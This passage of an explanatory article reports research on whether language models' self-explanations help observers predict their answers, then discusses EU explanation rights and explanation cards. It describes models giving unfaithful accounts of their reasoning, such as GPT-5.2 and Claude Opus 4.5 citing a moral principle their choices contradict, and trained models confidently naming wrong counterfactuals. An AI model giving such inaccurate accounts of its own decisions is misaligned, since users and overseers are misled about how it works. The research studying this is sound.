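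Eighteen language models from five families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five other models acted as observers (some of them belonged to the same families or were themselves among the 18). The researchers report the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, for example, the observers were right 71.2% of the time without the model's explanations and 81.4% with them. They improved by about 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so the normalised gain was 35.6%. The table gives the results for some of the models. The last column is the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

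| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

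The average gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. In tests with the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped more than the models' much longer reasoning notes.

Results from the smallest Qwen model show why the first phase matters. The model gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so an observer who had seen one answer could guess most of the others. When Mayne and colleagues withheld the original answer in the first phase, this model had the largest gain in its family, but most of that gain came from seeing the answer, and the model's explanations added little.

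### How much of the gain is about this particular model?

A plausible reason might help an observer even if it has nothing to do with the model. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the normalised gains, averaged over three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
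|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma models write no reasoning notes before answering, so notes cannot be why their own explanations were better.

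The replacement text in the middle column depends on the input and the answer but on nothing else about the model it is supposed to explain, so it is trivial by the condition derived earlier. Yet it produced between 88% and 95% of the gain.

This is possible because the observers are far from ideal. Without an explanation, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. The models' own explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A reason from another model may correct the same mistake. It can also remind the observer which features usually affect language models' answers, something an ideal observer would already know, and the same features may well affect the models in the experiment.

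Random highlighting helped people judge hotel reviews in much the same way. So the full gain measures how useful the text is to a particular observer, and the difference between the columns is better evidence of what the text reveals about the individual model. With a baseline near 72%, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalised gain is only about half a percentage point to a little over one point of accuracy. The difference was larger, at 3.4 to 8.9 points, in a separate comparison where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations.

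In one case from that pair, non-trivial explanations distinguished two models that had made the same prediction. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed version, she had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted these answers correctly from the models' own explanations and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

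### Explanations that exclude the true model

A model's account of itself may be false, like the clerk's invented reason, and a reader who believes a false account will rule out the model she is trying to understand. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both cases, and the stated principle could not explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 contradicted itself in a similar way on the same question.

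On these moral dilemmas, the average gain across all models was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and several models had negative gains. The normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, so observers did considerably worse with its explanations than without them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's answer wrongly after reading it. The label is somewhat harsh, because some observers might have been wrong without the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable, since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. An observer who always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, less than half of that, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

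The models did not seem to be hiding their use of sensitive features. When they predicted incomes, their explanations were misleading about as often whether or not race, sex or age had changed, but more often when education had changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. They leave open whether the result would hold for a model with an incentive to conceal its reasons.

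### The gain depends on the observer and the questions

Evidence that only makes an answer more likely can increase predictive gain, but it doesn't meet the definition of an informative explanation. Because predictive gain is an average over the chosen questions, it doesn't guarantee anything about the next case. In this experiment, the gain shrank as the changed input moved further from the original.

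How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. The weakest observer in the experiment improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest only from 79.4% to 84.2%. A better observer can work out more from the original answer, which leaves less for the explanation to add.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a two-phase test with both people and language models as observers. According to Mayne and colleagues, the results were also positive, though the test covered only one subject area and used changed questions written by a language model.

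The findings were less encouraging for open-ended questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes by comparing observers given only the transcript with observers also given the explanation. The explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

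After additional training, the models' explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones worse. The trained models confidently named specific changes that they said would have altered their behaviour, but they were often wrong. Such a specific claim rules out more candidate models than a vague one, so it is less trivial by the test. But it helps an observer only if the model being explained is among the candidates that remain.

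## Explanations owed to people: European law and explanation cards

An applicant refused a loan by a bank's software usually cannot run that software again, whereas someone who distrusts a language model's account of itself can ask the model another question. The applicant therefore depends on what the law obliges the bank to tell her. In the European Union, she may have a right to an explanation under the AI Act of 2024 or the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

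### Article 86 of the AI Act

The current text of *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the decision and of the "main elements" of the decision itself. She claims them from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the bank even if another company developed the software.

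The right applies only if the bank based its decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. She must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes that Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. Article 86 excludes one area of Annex III, critical infrastructure.

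The date the right begins is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading the article has applied since the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026.

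However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies, and the amended text does not settle the point. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. If a bank's scoring system is in use before Chapter III takes effect for it, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An applicant whom a bank refuses in October 2026 therefore cannot count on Article 86.

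Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR does so for decisions made solely by automated means, which is why a legal commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc describes Article 86 as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a score.

### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

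Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough.

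She asked how the agency had arrived at this result. It told her little more than that it had combined certain socio-demographic data about her with equal weight, and it withheld the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. When the authority that was supposed to enforce the ruling declined to act, she sued, and a court in Vienna referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

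The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to obtain the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

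### Whether an empty explanation could be enough

Neither law mentions candidate models, so applying the triviality test to these laws is an analysis, not a statement of what they mean.

Suppose the bank writes, "Our software calculated your score, and our staff refused every applicant below the threshold." This describes the role of the AI system, as Article 86 requires. But it is trivial, because it could be true whichever model produced the score. It may still be useful, because the applicant learns that nobody considered her circumstances individually. The test doesn't count this because it covers only what she learns about the model.

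Explaining the "main elements of the decision" requires more. "Your application did not meet our criteria" would hardly count as a clear and meaningful explanation, because it doesn't identify any element. "The main reason was your debts" identifies one, and if the bank has checked that the model would have scored the applicant higher with fewer debts, it rules out every model that would not have. Over a flexible class of models this explanation is still uninformative, but nothing in the wording of Article 86 requires the bank to say how the model treats anyone else.

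The Court's judgment on the GDPR may accept explanations that the definition of informativeness rejects, and it rejects some that the definition accepts. The Court's example of what might suffice is a counterfactual. A counterfactual that alters a single input is weak, and weak counterfactuals are uninformative over trees of unlimited depth. A complete formula leaves only one candidate and reduces the complexity to zero, but it does not satisfy the Court if the customer cannot understand it. A bank that disclosed only the catalogue number of its lending rule would fail for the same reason. The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" also excludes a reason that a clerk made up without looking at the model, however plausible it sounds.

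The Tübingen researchers took a stricter view in their 2025 paper and argued that current local explanations are hard to reconcile with the AI Act. This follows if an explanation has to support conclusions about how a complex model behaves at other inputs. Article 13, which covers what the provider owes the deployer, comes closer to such a requirement than Article 86. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A bank that scores thousands of people needs to know more than what would have changed one person's score.

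An affected person may need an explanation only to provide grounds for a complaint. According to a recital of the AI Act (as copied on the website Springlex), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court.

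In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Mittelstadt and Russell, took a similar approach to the GDPR. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change. Counterfactuals suited these aims because a company can provide them without disclosing its model. On this view, a counterfactual that only exposes an error in the bank's records has served its purpose.

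### When the bank chooses the explanation

Some of the Tübingen researchers had already disputed that post-hoc explanations can help someone contest a decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguished cooperative from adversarial situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative situation, everybody wants the explanation to be as helpful as possible, as when a company develops software for detecting skin cancer together with the doctors who use it. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated against her, while the bank has an interest in making its decision impossible to contest.

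The bank can usually choose the explanation method and its settings, and several explanations may be correct for the same model. Bordt and colleagues argue that this lets the bank select the explanation that suits it, in ways the applicant cannot detect.

Suppose a model refuses a loan to everyone over 60 who earns less than €40,000. An applicant who is 63 and earns €35,000 would have got the loan if she had earned €40,000 or if she had been 60. The bank tells her only the income counterfactual. This explanation is non-trivial because it rules out every model that would still refuse her at €40,000. But she can't rule out models that ignore age, so she has no evidence of age discrimination. The bank's explanation is true but omits the age counterfactual, which she could have used in court.

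When Bordt and colleagues wrote, the AI Act was still a draft, and they found no general duty to explain in it. Article 86 has since created such a duty for some systems, but it does not specify which of several correct explanations a bank must choose. Bordt and colleagues also concluded that if society is unwilling to leave companies any discretion, it has to forbid black-box models for the decisions in question and require models that people can inspect directly.

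### What an explanation card contains

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther and colleagues propose keeping the usual methods but making providers say what follows from each explanation. An *explanation card* gives the explanation and a guarantee about where it holds, both in plain language. It also warns readers about conclusions they should not draw. The format depends on the method and the audience, so a card for a loan applicant looks different from one for a doctor.

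Their main example uses a decision tree trained on historical German credit data. Its card contains the following information:

| Part of the card | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system refused her because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and save 100 DM. |
| Where the advice stays valid | It holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other possible credits make no difference. |
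| Warning | Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her financially, may alter the decision. |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 years with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. |

The condition about the checking account matters because an applicant who sees only the counterfactual might open a checking account along with the savings account and unknowingly lose the guarantee.

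The example also shows how hard it is to word a card well. The advice is to save 100 DM, but the guarantee covers savings *above* 100 DM, so it may not cover someone who saves exactly that amount. An applicant of 26 may also turn 27 while she saves. It is unclear whether that matters, because the card's warning about other features could cover age only under "etc."

A second card shows a prediction of low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. To change the prediction, it lists a master's degree and 32 hours a week. This still holds if she works more than 32 hours, but not if her education goes beyond a master's degree, so a reader would be wrong to assume that more education can only help.

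### Which guarantees make a counterfactual informative

Three conditions underlie these cards. The model approves an input x if f(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The applicant is x₀ and the counterfactual is x_C.

*Monotonicity* means that going further in the recommended direction does no harm. For a single counterfactual and a feature j, such as savings, it requires

f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0,

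where λeⱼ raises feature j by λ and leaves everything else unchanged.

*Stability of the counterfactual* means that the model approves everyone in a whole box around x_C. There must be lower limits l and upper limits u for the features, with l < x_C < u, such that

f(x) ≥ t for all x with l < x < u.

Some of the limits may be infinite, in which case the box is open on that side.

*Stability around the input* means that the same change works for people similar to the applicant. There must be a box around x₀ in which

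f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for all x with l < x < u.

Everyone in this box is refused now and would be approved after making the same change as the applicant.

With a decision tree, the provider can read both boxes from the leaves. In the earlier case, a 32-year-old has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and the bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. Suppose x_C is in a leaf that approves people aged 25 to 40 with incomes above $45,000 and balances above $12,000. This leaf is the first box. If she reapplies at 34 with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, she is inside the box, so the bank approves her.

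For the second box, suppose she is now in a leaf that refuses everyone with less than $6,000. Adding $10,000, as advised, moves people into the approving leaf only if they start with more than $2,000. The advice is therefore guaranteed to work for people aged 25 to 40 who earn more than $45,000 and have between $2,000 and $6,000. Someone with $1,000 would get the same refusal, but adding $10,000 would leave her with $11,000, too little for the approving leaf.

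Günther and colleagues prove that either form of stability makes a counterfactual informative for every sample size n, even if the candidates include all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1. For the first form, the proof applies the argument for perfect anchors to the box around x_C.

The size of the drop also follows as it did for anchors. Before the explanation, the complexity is 1/2, the highest possible value for outputs between 0 and 1. Afterwards, an input inside the box with the label −1 costs at least t, because no remaining candidate can go below t there. If P is the share of the population in the box, then for every n

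Rₙ(F_explain) = 1/2 − tP/2.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a box that contains 10% of the population, the complexity falls from 0.5 to 0.475. If the box contains a millionth of the population, the complexity falls by only 0.00000025, so the card has to include the limits of the box.

Under the companion theorem, a counterfactual with neither form of stability is uninformative over this class. Read literally, the theorem covers almost no cases. If a continuous function is above t at x_C, it is also above t in some small box around x_C, so nearly every counterfactual for these models is stable. The proofs make sense if "stable" means that the provider reports the box. If the provider doesn't report the box's limits, the applicant knows that some box exists, but it could be too small to contain any sampled input.

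Monotonicity alone does not make the explanation informative either, because it guarantees approval only along a line that starts at x_C, and a random applicant practically never falls on that line when the data are continuous. The proof needs at least two features. If income is the only feature, everyone who earns more than x_C lies on the line, and the guarantee is informative. Even a promise to approve every combination of higher income and higher balance would be uninformative if age were continuous and the promise applied only to people of exactly the applicant's age. Once the bank adds an age range, the promise covers a box and becomes informative.

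The researchers compare their regions to anchors. The card extends a statement about one imaginary person to a group, much as a guarantee of local stability extends a gradient's explanation of one input to nearby inputs.

### A card for Shapley values

The second type of card is for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. Suppose a patient is 43 and the Shapley value for her age is −0.22. A doctor may look at a plot of many patients, see that this value rises with age, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if she were older. This can be wrong, because changing her age may also change the Shapley values of her other features. In one example, the plot rises with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

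To reveal such cases, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and records how the prediction changes. Dotted lines on the card mark the largest and smallest changes. The plot is a fair guide to the effect of age in this group if the lines are close together, but the card makes clear that the doctor should not use it for that purpose if they are far apart.

A theorem similar to the one for counterfactuals shows that Shapley values become informative if the provider guarantees that they change little within a region of positive probability. For outputs between 0 and 1, it is enough that the permitted changes for all features add up to less than 0.5. But the guarantee must hold for every possible patient in the region. The dotted lines are useful evidence about the model, but they don't provide this guarantee because they come from 50 real patients, and another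 patient could fall outside them.

### Who would check a card, and at what cost

Günther and colleagues want to shift responsibility for interpretation from users to providers. The provider has access to the model, runs the extra analyses and fills in a text template, which software can do automatically. The researchers do not estimate the cost or name anyone who would check the result. In the adversarial situation that Bordt and colleagues describe, the bank has a reason to exaggerate the size of the box.

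The difficulty of a check depends mostly on the type of model. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, and an inspector who has the tree can read the exact limits of every box from it. A random forest is harder to check. One safe method is to find the leaf that contains x_C in each tree and keep only the region these leaves share. No tree changes its output there, so the approval is certain, but with hundreds of trees the region may be tiny. The paper gives no method for establishing such a box for neural networks.

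An inspector who can only query the model could test random inputs from the box. If the model approves all of 3,000 inputs, she can be 95% confident that it refuses at most about 0.1% of the box. That would satisfy most applicants, but according to the theorem, a box with even a few unknown exceptions is no better than an imperfect anchor over flexible classes.

Applicants have fewer options. One refused person whose data lie inside the box is enough to prove a card false, but applicants would have to compare their letters to find that person. The earlier auditing results show that this quickly becomes hopeless when the regions are small.

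Public authorities that protect fundamental rights could help. Under the Omnibus, they can obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which may request it from the provider or deployer. A card in that documentation is still only a claim by the bank, so an authority checking it would also need access to the model. A solution might resemble the trade secrets procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which lets a court or supervisory authority examine information that the applicant may not see.

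Bordt and colleagues object that anyone able to test explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly. An inspector who suspects age discrimination can change the ages in a thousand applications and see whether the decisions change, without reading any cards. The cards would then mainly benefit applicants, who need to know what to do next.

The researchers have not yet tested whether explanation cards prevent misunderstandings, and they leave user studies to future work. Their loan card comes from a single decision tree, a kind of model that a bank could publish in full. The card's guarantee covers only the model that refused the applicant. If she needs two years to save the money, the bank may have replaced that model by the time she reapplies, and nothing on the card commits the bank to honouring its advice.
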